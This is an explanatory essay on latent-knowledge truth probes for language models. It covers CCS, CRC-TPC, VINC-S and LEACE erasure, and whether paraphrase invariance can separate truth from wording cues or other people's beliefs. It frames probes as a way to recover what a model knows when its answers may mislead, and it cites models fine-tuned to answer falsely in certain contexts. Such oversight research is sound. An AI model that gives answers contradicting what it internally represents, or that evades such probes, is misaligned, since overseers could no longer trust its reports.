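# Paraphrase invariance as a constraint on latent-knowledge probes

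## Probes, truth and paraphrases: the background

A latent-knowledge probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. Researchers build such probes because a model's written answer can be wrong even when its internal state encodes the right one. Some researchers have proposed that these probes satisfy paraphrase invariance, which means that a probe's score stays the same when the statement is reworded. They proposed this constraint because a probe can learn to detect how the true sentences in its training data are phrased rather than whether they are true.

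TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions about common misconceptions, pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) counted the words in the true and false answers and found "nothing" in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones. The truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens. A probe trained on those answers can therefore do fairly well by treating "nothing" as a mark of truth. Such a probe would score "Nothing happens to your joints when you crack your knuckles" higher than "Cracking your knuckles leaves your joints unharmed", though both state the same fact.

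That probe is hypothetical, but Namjoo and colleagues ran a similar test on a real one. They trained a linear classifier on TruthfulQA answers, using the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. On 131 new pairs written in an ordinary style, it picked the true answer 63.4% of the time. On another 131 pairs, where the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length typical of true TruthfulQA answers and the true ones were bare assertions, it scored 26.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The second set contained new questions, not rewordings of the old ones, so style may not explain the whole drop. It probably explains much of it, because training on a subset with the worst wording cues removed raised the score to 45.0%, while training on a random subset of the same size gave 24.2%. Llama was the worst case among nine models, four of which stayed above 50%.

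### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-J, an open model used in many of the early experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies. Researchers call a direction a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the model. Most truth probes read the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. One standard probe that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines applies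 logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, to the final-token activations of short factual statements.

The simplest supervised version is the difference-in-means probe. Its direction is the mean activation of statements labelled true minus the mean activation of statements labelled false. A new statement's score is the inner product of its activation with that direction.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If rewording lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC on the reworded set would not change, even though the probe might switch many statements from "true" to "false". A good AUROC on paraphrases therefore does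 not establish paraphrase invariance.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano and his research organisation ARC described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, summarises the problem as follows: if a system knows things that its makers don't, they have no sure way of recovering that information. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave reasons to doubt a model's answers when it is asked directly. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and one trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Both faults come from the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so a larger model won't necessarily be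 free of them.

There is some evidence that activations can carry an answer that the output contradicts. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions. However, these models were built for the experiment, and their errors were of a known kind. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested existing and new techniques against three realistic difficulties, and none did reliably well.

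The questions that matter most for ELK are the ones whose answers people can't check, so nobody can label them. A probe trained on human labels may also end up tracking what a human would say. A method that uses no labels is attractive for both reasons.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues proposed such a method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on negation consistency, the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. They argued that few features inside a model other than truth are likely to satisfy this requirement.

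The method starts from contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two texts that ask the same yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", with one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One answer is true and the other false, but the method does not require knowing which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations.

CCS then normalises each half separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This is needed because the two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in truth. Without normalisation, a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would give probability 1 to one half of every pair and 0 to the other, which satisfies negation consistency perfectly. CCS therefore already guards against one wording cue, the one introduced by the way it constructs the pairs.

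The probe then maps each normalised activation to a probability of being true. Write p⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and p⁻ for that of the "No" text. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

CCS adds the consistency and confidence terms for each pair, then averages the sums over all pairs. Suppose the probe scores a pair 0.9 and 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01, because the two probabilities sum to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, because the lower probability is above 0. The loss for this pair is 0.05.

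A probe that gives 0.5 to every text is uninformative, but its probabilities for each pair sum to one, so its consistency term is zero, lower than the informative probe's 0.01. Training on the consistency term alone would therefore favour the uninformative probe. The confidence term adds 0.5² = 0.25 to that probe's loss on every pair, bringing its total to 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the informative probe. (The best constant answer is 0.4, with a loss of 0.2.) The confidence term isn't enough by itself either, because it would be zero for a probe that gave 0 to every text.

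To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the example that is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But the loss would also be 0.05 if the scores were swapped, with 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No". The loss therefore can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, and in practice researchers use labelled examples to decide which direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

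On that basis CCS averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Choosing the orientation this way raises any probe's measured accuracy. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a follow-up post, showed that probes with random weights reach about 75% on some easy datasets when the better sign is chosen, although CCS did better. More troublingly, rerunning CCS many times, each time excluding the directions already found, produced at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions with accuracies close to that of the first. The CCS loss therefore leaves many directions to choose from, and a further constraint might help narrow the choice.

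Burns and colleagues also described a simpler related method, CRC-TPC. Its probe is the top principal component of the differences between the two activations in each contrast pair, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. This method also needs no labels, except to determine which end of the direction corresponds to "true".

### Paraphrase clusters and surface shortcuts

A paraphrase cluster is a set of differently worded statements intended to have the same meaning, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital city is Canberra". Paraphrase invariance requires a probe to give every statement in a cluster the same score. EleutherAI built this constraint into a method called VINC-S. It derived the constraint from the intuition that a logically consistent person should give roughly the same credence to statements with similar meanings.

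A probe can be consistent under negation without being invariant under paraphrase. For example, it might score a contrast pair 0.9 and 0.1 in one wording, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. The CCS loss is a near-perfect 0.01 in both cases, yet the probe classifies the same claim as true in one wording and false in the other. The original CCS experiments did not rule this out. They used between 8 and 13 prompt templates per dataset, so each probe trained on several versions of the same questions, but the loss had no term linking a question's scores across templates. Invariance only makes sense alongside other requirements, because a probe that gives everything the same score satisfies it trivially.

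The constraint is meant to exclude surface shortcuts, which are features of wording or sentence form that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with truth, such as the word "nothing" in TruthfulQA. They are much more common in some datasets than in others. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of standard true-false datasets, without using a language model. The classifiers scored 46%, no better than chance, on statements about which country a city is in, and 99% on statements that one number is larger than another.

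A shortcut that strong can make a probe fail when the wording changes. Garg took the wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, and it got every one wrong. The published difference-in-means probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model was right on only 7% of them, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model on 55%. Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the meaning, so this is not a test of paraphrase, but the result suggests that the smaller model's probe was detecting something close to the sentence pattern.

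Truth probes can also detect more than wording. When the training data included both "larger than" and "smaller than", the same kind of probe reached 97% accuracy on Spanish-English translations, where the wording classifier was at chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that probes trained only on simple statements generalized well to logical transformations of them and to question answering.

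### Answers, activations and verdicts

"Invariant under paraphrase" can describe the model's answers, its activations or the probe's output, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Invariance of a model's answers is tested on its outputs, by asking the same factual question in two wordings and checking whether the replies agree. Outputs can change for reasons that leave the internal state largely intact. When Burns and colleagues put a string of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A misleading preamble is not a paraphrase, but this result shows that a change to the prompt can make a model's answers less accurate without making a probe less accurate.

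Activations are never strictly invariant under paraphrase, because they also encode a text's words and their order. The useful test is whether the activations of true and false statements remain separable after rewording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) check this by training a new probe on the altered statements. If even the new probe does badly, they attribute the failure to the model's representation.

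The same trained probe is applied to both wordings without retraining. For a linear probe with direction w and two activations x₁ and x₂, the scores are equal exactly when w · (x₁ − x₂) = 0, however much the activations differ in directions orthogonal to w. Conversely, a probe can fail on new material even though the activations still contain the answer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe failed in this way, but a probe fitted on more varied examples recovered the truth from the model's final layer with an AUROC of 1.000.

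The remedy depends on which of these fails. If only the verdict changes and a fresh probe would work, the remedy is better probe training, and a paraphrase constraint is one candidate. If the activations no longer separate true from false, no constraint on the probe can restore the information. And if the model treats two wordings as different claims, a probe forced to score them alike would misrepresent how the model treats them.

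Supporters and critics of the constraint disagree about whether it brings a probe closer to what the model represents as true or only makes its scores steadier. Supporters argue that a score for truth must stay the same when a statement is reworded, while a score based on a surface shortcut usually won't, so the constraint should discard bad probes and keep good ones. Critics build on a proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. They reply that many features besides truth, such as what a particular person believes, are just as stable under rewording, so the constraint cannot single out truth.

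## The case for building paraphrase invariance into a probe

### Coherent beliefs and data augmentation

Someone who is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia should also be about 90% sure that Australia's capital city is Canberra. EleutherAI based its case for paraphrase invariance on this intuition. Probability theory requires logically equivalent statements to have equal probability, but paraphrases are rarely exact equivalents, so EleutherAI asked only for roughly equal credence. Burns and colleagues named additional consistency constraints as one way to improve CCS, and paraphrase invariance is an obvious candidate.

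The theorem applies to coherent believers, and a language model may not be one. EleutherAI thought its argument for the constraint was more likely to hold for future, more capable models.

A second argument comes from computer vision. Researchers often use data augmentation, which adds flipped or cropped copies of each photograph to an image classifier's training data, because a cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Some also penalise the classifier when its predictions for the altered copies differ, and EleutherAI cited work in which this penalty improved classifiers, including some trained on partly labelled data. Paraphrasing likewise changes a statement's wording but preserves its truth value, so EleutherAI expected a similar penalty to help a truth probe.

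The argument from augmentation doesn't assume that the model is coherent. If the first sentence about Canberra is true, so is the second, regardless of what the model believes. The argument therefore supports the constraint for a probe meant to detect truth, while the argument from coherence supports it for a probe meant to detect what the model believes. These aims diverge when a model is inconsistent. The argument from augmentation does assume that the paraphrases keep the meaning, which automatic paraphrasing doesn't guarantee.

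An image classifier learns what to detect from labels, and it learns only what to ignore from augmentation. A label-free probe can use paraphrases to narrow its choice of direction, but it needs another signal to find a direction that represents truth. In EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, that signal comes mostly from contrast pairs.

### Negation consistency inside CRC-TPC

VINC-S extends CRC-TPC, the principal-component method. Burns and colleagues reasoned that the two texts in a pair differ little except that one is true and the other false, so the main difference between their activations should relate to truth. In their tests, CRC-TPC averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS. But it has no explicit consistency term, and at first sight there is little reason to expect the largest difference to concern truth.

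EleutherAI's answer was that CRC-TPC rewards consistency implicitly. Let w be a direction of length one. Let a be the score it gives to the "Yes" half of a pair, and b the score it gives to the "No" half. CRC-TPC finds the w for which a − b varies most across pairs. A standard identity splits that variance into parts:

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance of a and b is negative when a high "Yes" score tends to go with a low "No" score, so subtracting it makes the total larger. CRC-TPC therefore favours directions along which the two scores move in opposite ways, as the scores of a statement and its negation should. The two variance terms favour directions that spread the scores out, which is similar to the role of the confidence term in CCS.

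This is a weak form of negation consistency, since a large variance can make up for a lack of negative covariance. Suppose truth is +1 in one half of each pair and −1 in the other, with "Yes" correct half the time. Each half has a variance of 1 and the covariance is −1, so truth contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the variance of the difference. A feature that varied independently in the two halves, with a variance of 5 in each, would contribute 10. CRC-TPC would select that feature over truth, although the feature isn't consistent under negation at all.

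### Adding paraphrases

The letters in VINC-S stand for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method starts from n propositions, each written in k phrasings, and each phrasing has a "Yes" version and a "No" version.

EleutherAI first averages the activations over the k phrasings of a proposition, separately for each half. This gives every proposition two centroids, x̄⁺ and x̄⁻. The variance identity then applies to the centroids instead of to single texts:

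confidence = Var(w · x̄⁺) + Var(w · x̄⁻)

consistency = −2 Cov(w · x̄⁺, w · x̄⁻)

Both are computed across propositions. The paraphrase term looks inside each cluster. For each proposition it takes the variance of the k scores, and it averages these variances over all propositions:

spread = average over i of Var(w · xᵢ⁺) + average over i of Var(w · xᵢ⁻)

Here xᵢ⁺ runs over the k phrasings of the "Yes" half of proposition i, and xᵢ⁻ over those of the "No" half. The spread is zero exactly when all the phrasings in every cluster get the same score. VINC-S only penalises spread, so it can still select a direction whose scores differ slightly between paraphrases.

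The last term is optional and uses labels. It takes the mean activation of true statements and the mean activation of false ones, and measures the variance between those two points along w. The difference-in-means direction makes this term as large as possible. The whole objective, which w should maximise, is

α · confidence + γ · consistency − β · spread + σ · supervision

where the four weights are zero or positive. With only σ switched on, VINC-S reduces to the difference-in-means probe. With α and γ equal and the other two at zero, it reduces to CRC-TPC applied to centroids.

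### Solving for the direction

The variance of the scores w · x equals wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every term in the objective has this form, so one can add the matrices together, with their weights, into a single matrix A. The spread enters A with a minus sign. For GPT-J, A has 4,096 rows and columns. The task is then to maximise wᵀAw over directions of length one. (Without the limit on length, doubling w would quadruple the objective.)

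The method of Lagrange multipliers reduces this to Aw = λw. The solutions are the eigenvectors of A, which A scales without turning, and λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. At an eigenvector the objective equals wᵀAw = λwᵀw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue.

EleutherAI stressed that this means the most positive eigenvalue, which may not be the one with the largest magnitude. The two are always the same in standard principal component analysis, because an ordinary covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. They can differ here because the matrix includes a penalty.

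The solution doesn't depend on a random starting point, which is an advantage over CCS. Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS from 30 random starts on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. In *CCS-Lib*, Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) describe VINC, the unsupervised version, as quicker to train than CCS, and their software package uses it by default. EleutherAI pointed out that A depends only on covariances, so researchers could update it batch by batch while a network is training. The winning direction still may not be a truth direction, but if it is wrong, the fault lies with the objective or the data and not the optimiser.

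As with CCS, the method doesn't determine which end of the direction w means "true". If w solves the problem, so does −w, because the minus signs cancel in wᵀAw. Paraphrases can't resolve this, because a probe that scores every false statement high is as stable under rewording as one that scores every true statement high. EleutherAI chose the orientation with the higher AUROC on some labelled examples.

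### An illustration with two features

This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms interact. Suppose activations contain only two features, which are independent and lie along perpendicular directions. The first is truth, which is +1 or −1 and flips between the halves of a pair, as before. The second is a wording feature, which is +2 or −2 depending on the phrasing and also flips between the halves.

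A prompt that offers two options could produce a feature like this. For example, a movie review might be followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this review is". Adding "positive" repeats the first option, and adding "negative" repeats the second. A phrasing that names the options in the opposite order reverses this pattern. A feature that recorded whether the text ends with the first option would flip within every pair and depend on the phrasing, but not on the review.

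Without clusters, CRC-TPC uses the difference within each pair. This difference is ±2 along the truth direction (variance 4) and ±4 along the wording direction (variance 16), so CRC-TPC returns the wording direction. If the phrasings are random, its answers are no better than guesses.

Many wording features don't cause this problem. If a phrasing makes both halves of a pair more formal by the same amount, the difference between the halves doesn't change, so the shift doesn't affect CRC-TPC. VINC-S keeps this protection only when confidence and consistency have equal weights, because a shared feature with variance v in each half contributes 2αv to the confidence term and −2γv to the consistency term. Paraphrases still have to deal with wording features that differ between the halves.

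Now suppose each cluster contains two randomly drawn phrasings, and the weights on confidence and consistency are both 1. Truth is the same in both phrasings, so it still scores 4 after averaging, and its spread is zero.

For the wording feature, half of the clusters contain one phrasing of each sort, and their centroid is 0. In the other clusters both phrasings agree, and the centroid is +2 or −2. The variance of the centroids is therefore 2 in each half of the pair. Confidence and consistency are 4 each, for a total of 8. The variance within a cluster is 4 when the phrasings disagree and 0 when they agree, which averages to 2, so the spread summed over both halves of the pair is 4. The wording direction therefore scores 8 − 4β and the truth direction scores 4, so truth scores higher only if the invariance weight β is greater than 1.

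With eight phrasings in each cluster, the variance of the wording centroids falls to 4/8 = 0.5 and wording scores 2 before any penalty, so averaging is enough without the penalty.

| Phrasings per cluster | Score of truth | Score of wording | Invariance weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | no weight is enough |
| 2 | 4 | 8 − 4β | above 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.33 − 5.33β | above 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 − 6β | anything above 0 |
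| 8 | 4 | 2 − 7β | none |

The last row also shows why the sign of the eigenvalue matters. With β = 2, wording scores 2 − 14 = −12. A routine that picked the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude would choose wording over truth, even though wording is the worst direction.

### Averaging compared with penalising

In the illustration, averaging achieves most of the penalty's intended effect without a weight to tune. This result depends on the phrasings being independent, but real paraphrases of a statement often share vocabulary and structure, especially if a single model wrote them all.

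Suppose two phrasings of the same proposition now agree on the wording feature three times out of four instead of half the time. With eight phrasings, the variance of the wording centroids rises from 0.5 to 2.25. Wording then scores 9 − 3.5β, and truth still scores 4. Averaging alone no longer makes truth score higher than wording, however many phrasings one adds, but an invariance weight β above about 1.43 does. I expect the penalty to be most useful when phrasings partly share their wording.

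If every paraphrase of a true answer about superstitions keeps the word "nothing", the feature for that word has zero spread within the cluster. Averaging also leaves it at full strength, so neither method can remove it.

Unlike averaging, the penalty also lowers the truth direction's score if rewording moves activations slightly along that direction. A direction along which nothing varies scores exactly zero, so with a large enough β it would score highest.

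When EleutherAI used the finished probe on a question, it also took the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores in each phrasing and averaged those differences across phrasings. Because the probe is linear, this is the same as scoring the difference between the two centroids. EleutherAI reported that combining scores this way had a large effect, and that good performance often required at least taking the difference.

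In the two-feature example, averaging over eight independent phrasings raises a poor probe's accuracy from 50% to about 96% without changing the probe. The probe's direction is 0.8 parts truth and 0.6 parts wording. On a single contrast pair, truth moves the score difference by 1.6 and wording moves it by 2.4 in a random direction, so wording always determines the sign and the probe is right half the time. With eight phrasings averaged, the probe is wrong only if at least seven of the eight wording effects point the wrong way, which happens in 9 cases out of 256.

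When a test averages over paraphrases, a probe that depends heavily on wording can therefore score almost as well as one that doesn't. EleutherAI used this averaging in all its tests and found that its added terms had only small effects, but the averaging may have hidden some of the invariance term's contribution. Averaging also requires writing several paraphrases of each sentence and running the model on all of them. If the invariance term works, a probe trained with it could classify a sentence from a single wording.

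### Erasing template identity

Some wording effects are easier to remove because researchers know their source. If every proposition appears in the same few templates, researchers can estimate how each template shifts the activations and undo the shift before fitting the probe. Burns and colleagues did this by normalising separately for each prompt template. EleutherAI instead used LEACE, a formula that removes information about a label from a set of vectors. They used it to remove information about which half of the contrast pair an activation came from and which paraphrase produced it.

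*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at a label exactly when all classes have the same mean vector. (The theorem covers convex losses, such as the one that logistic regression uses.) To erase a label in this sense, it is enough to make the class means equal. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the activations. W rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, P keeps only the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original vector. Of all the linear edits that equalise the means, this one changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance.

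The edit can be small in practice. In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting a person's gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. For a label with two values, the formula removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

How well this works against a wording shortcut depends on the choice of label. Suppose the wording feature in the illustration came from two fixed templates, with values of +2 and −2 in the "Yes" half and −2 and +2 in the "No" half. The feature would then have a mean of 0 in each half and for each template, so erasing the two labels separately would leave it untouched. Erasing the combination of half and template would remove it, because the four combinations have means of +2 or −2.

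Erasure can also damage the truth signal. If "Yes" were correct for 80% of the questions, truth would average +0.6 in the "Yes" half and −0.6 in the "No" half. Truth would then covary with the label, so equalising the means could remove part of the truth signal. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which prevents this.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the group means are equal. Suppose one template always gives a score of 0, while another gives −1 nine times out of ten and +9 once. Both average 0, but the first template outranks the second 90% of the time. And when a model generates paraphrases freely, there are no template labels to erase, so invariance has to come from averaging and the penalty.

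### Other closed-form probes

VINC-S belongs to a small family of probes that balance variances and covariances within contrast pairs. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, proposed a loss that rewards the variance of the difference a − b and penalises the variance of the sum a + b. Their probe maximises

(1 − λ) Var(a − b) − λ Var(a + b)

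where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the eigenvalue above. Expanding both variances gives

(1 − 2λ)[Var(a) + Var(b)] − 2 Cov(a, b)

These are the confidence and consistency terms of VINC-S, weighted 1 − 2λ and 1. At λ = 0 the formula is CRC-TPC. At λ = 1/2 the variance terms vanish and only the negative covariance remains.

With λ tuned for accuracy, the probe averaged 75.6%, compared with 73.1% for the top principal component and 71.1% for CCS. Fry and colleagues used labels to tune λ, so the gain isn't label-free. They concluded that several losses work about equally well and that CCS succeeds because of its contrast pairs. If the same holds for paraphrases, varied clusters may matter more than the exact form of the penalty.

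Schouten and Bloem tested the version with only negative covariance on Llama-2-7b. When they read activations at the full stop after the answer, CRC-TPC scored 56%, 51% and 53% on three datasets, while the covariance-only probe scored 93%, 99% and 93%. The differences did contain the truth signal, since their second or fourth principal component reached between 92% and 97%. CRC-TPC probably scored low because of the weakness described earlier, in which a feature with high variance outweighs a more consistent one.

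They argued that a probe should be consistent relative to how much its scores vary. If activations barely change along a direction, every statement gets nearly the same score, so consistency along that direction means little. The same objection applies to paraphrase invariance. Schouten and Bloem therefore also tried a ratio, dividing the variance of the difference by the total variance of the two halves.

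In the two-feature illustration, this ratio is 4/2 = 2 for truth and 16/8 = 2 for wording. Wording loses the advantage of its size but still ties with truth, because it flips between the halves just as perfectly. Information about rewording can break this tie, which better use of contrast pairs can't do, and this is the best reason to treat paraphrase invariance as a separate constraint.

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) look for directions with a high ratio between how much activations move when the meaning changes and how much they move when only the wording does. The solution again comes from an eigenvector problem, with a small constant added to the paraphrase variance. Without that constant, any direction along which the few available paraphrases happened not to vary would have an infinite ratio.

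If contrast pairs supplied the changes of meaning and the constant were 1, truth in the illustration would score 4/1 = 4 and wording 16/9, or about 1.8. Truth would then rank higher with only two phrasings and no averaging. Dasgupta and colleagues used the directions to identify which language model had produced a set of activations, not to probe for truth, and they allowed any kind of change in meaning. They found that changes of meaning move activations mostly outside the directions in which paraphrases move them. This is mildly encouraging for a paraphrase penalty, which would be harmful if the two sets of directions overlapped heavily.

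No version of this penalty is likely to remove the sentiment feature that Schouten and Bloem found on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. Their top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as dinner guests being gracious or going hungry. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Rewording "His guests went hungry" would leave it just as unpleasant, so the sentiment direction would pass a test of paraphrase invariance as easily as a truth direction would.

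## The case that paraphrase invariance cannot single out truth

Critics of the constraint argue that sentiment isn't an isolated exception, and they start from a result about negation consistency.

### Zero loss for any labelling

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any way of sorting questions into "yes" and "no", there is a probe that gives exactly those answers and has a CCS loss of zero. The sorting can be as arbitrary as one likes. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest. The probe gives the value h to the "Yes" text of each pair and 1 − h to the "No" text. Both terms of the loss then vanish:

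consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

"Are cats mammals?" has three words, so h is 0. The probe assigns 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", which is a confident answer that cats are not mammals, but the loss is still zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues added a second theorem, which starts from any existing probe. It replaces both of the probe's probabilities with one minus their value wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired labelling. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from 0.85 to 0.15 but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it is low only when a probability is near 0, so the theorem uses a corrected version that treats 0 and 1 alike. The total loss is then 0.02 both before and after the replacement.

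These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. That depends on the activations, the prompt and the optimiser, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

### Banana, shed and Alice

The researchers built contrast pairs from movie reviews, with one text in each pair ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then appended "Banana" to both texts in the pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They ran the texts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and trained each type of probe from 50 random starts.

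The label-free methods classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the word "Banana" or "Shed" was inserted. The top principal component and a clustering method mostly separated the reviews by inserted word instead. CCS results split into two groups, and in one of them a substantial number of probes identified the inserted word 100% of the time.

CCS answers a question by comparing the two texts in a pair, so a probe can reach 100% only if the difference between them depends on the inserted word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same score, which violates negation consistency. Chinchilla's activations must therefore contain a feature for the combination of label and word. This feature is high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. It flips within every pair, as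 the theorem's construction requires.

The effect varied by dataset and model. On DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, the principal-component and clustering methods found Chinchilla's correct answers despite the inserted words. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also more resistant to them.

A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several in T5-FLAN-XXL.

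Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probes may have detected whether the word in Alice's view matched the word at the end of the text, rather than tracking an opinion. Paraphrases could help to distinguish these explanations. If some versions said that Alice found the review "favourable", a feature for matching words would change within the cluster, so paraphrase invariance would count against it. It would not count against a feature for agreement with Alice, which would stay the same.

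In a third experiment, Alice never gave her opinion on the text. The prompt described her as disliking capitalism and giving the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, but performed well on other topics. The other label-free methods stayed accurate, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the experiments with stated opinions.

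Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the label-free methods failed to select them. Using several prompt templates instead of one made little difference to performance on the unmodified datasets. This is only weak evidence about paraphrase invariance, because the CCS loss doesn't reward it.

### Extending the argument to paraphrases

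Farquhar and colleagues expected that methods with additional consistency properties could avoid crude distractions like "Banana" but would still be vulnerable to features that represent someone else's beliefs. They stated their theorems only for the CCS loss, but their construction extends to paraphrases in one step.

Suppose a labelling gives all phrasings of a proposition the same label, and the probe gives that label to the "Yes" half of each phrasing and one minus the label to the "No" half. The CCS loss is zero for the same reason as before, and the spread within each cluster is zero because its scores are identical. A rule such as "most people believe this" produces such a labelling, but the rule about even numbers of words does not, because rewording can change the number of words.

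Suppose there are 100 propositions with 5 phrasings each, making 500 yes-no questions. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to label them. If all phrasings of a proposition must share a label, there is one free choice per proposition, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, or about 10³⁰. The constraint therefore eliminates all but one in every 2⁴⁰⁰ labellings. Provided that the paraphrases keep their meaning, the true labelling is among those that remain, but so is every other labelling that depends only on the proposition.

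Adding more paraphrases doesn't reduce the number of labellings that satisfy paraphrase invariance. With 50 phrasings for each of the 100 propositions, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and the constraint would still leave 2¹⁰⁰. Requiring logical consistency between propositions would reduce this number, because it rules out labellings that mark one proposition true and something it entails false. But the beliefs of a coherent but mistaken person would still satisfy every such rule.

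The counting argument is limited because it treats all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings alike, and most of them correspond to nothing a language model is likely to represent. The few that a model probably does represent are a more serious problem for paraphrase invariance.

### Opinions as a rival to truth

Farquhar and colleagues argued that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. There is some direct evidence that models represent the beliefs of others. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, describe work by Zhu and others on short stories in which a character may hold a false belief. Linear probes accurately recovered both what the character believed and what was true in the story. Schouten and colleagues largely kept specific people out of their own test data to reduce the risk of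 detecting those people's beliefs, but acknowledged that a model's beliefs are still hard to separate from commonly held ones.

We can extend the two-feature example from the case for VINC-S to show how such a feature affects the objective. In that example, truth was +1 or −1 and flipped within each pair. We add an opinion feature that is +1.5 or −1.5 and lies along its own perpendicular direction. It also flips within each pair, because a person who agrees with "Yes" disagrees with "No". We assume it is independent of truth and the same in every phrasing.

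The opinion feature has a variance of 2.25 in each half of the pair, so its confidence and consistency are both 4.5. With both weighted at 1, the opinion feature scores 9, while the truth feature scores 4. Neither averaging nor the invariance term, at any weight β, changes these scores, because both features are the same in every phrasing.

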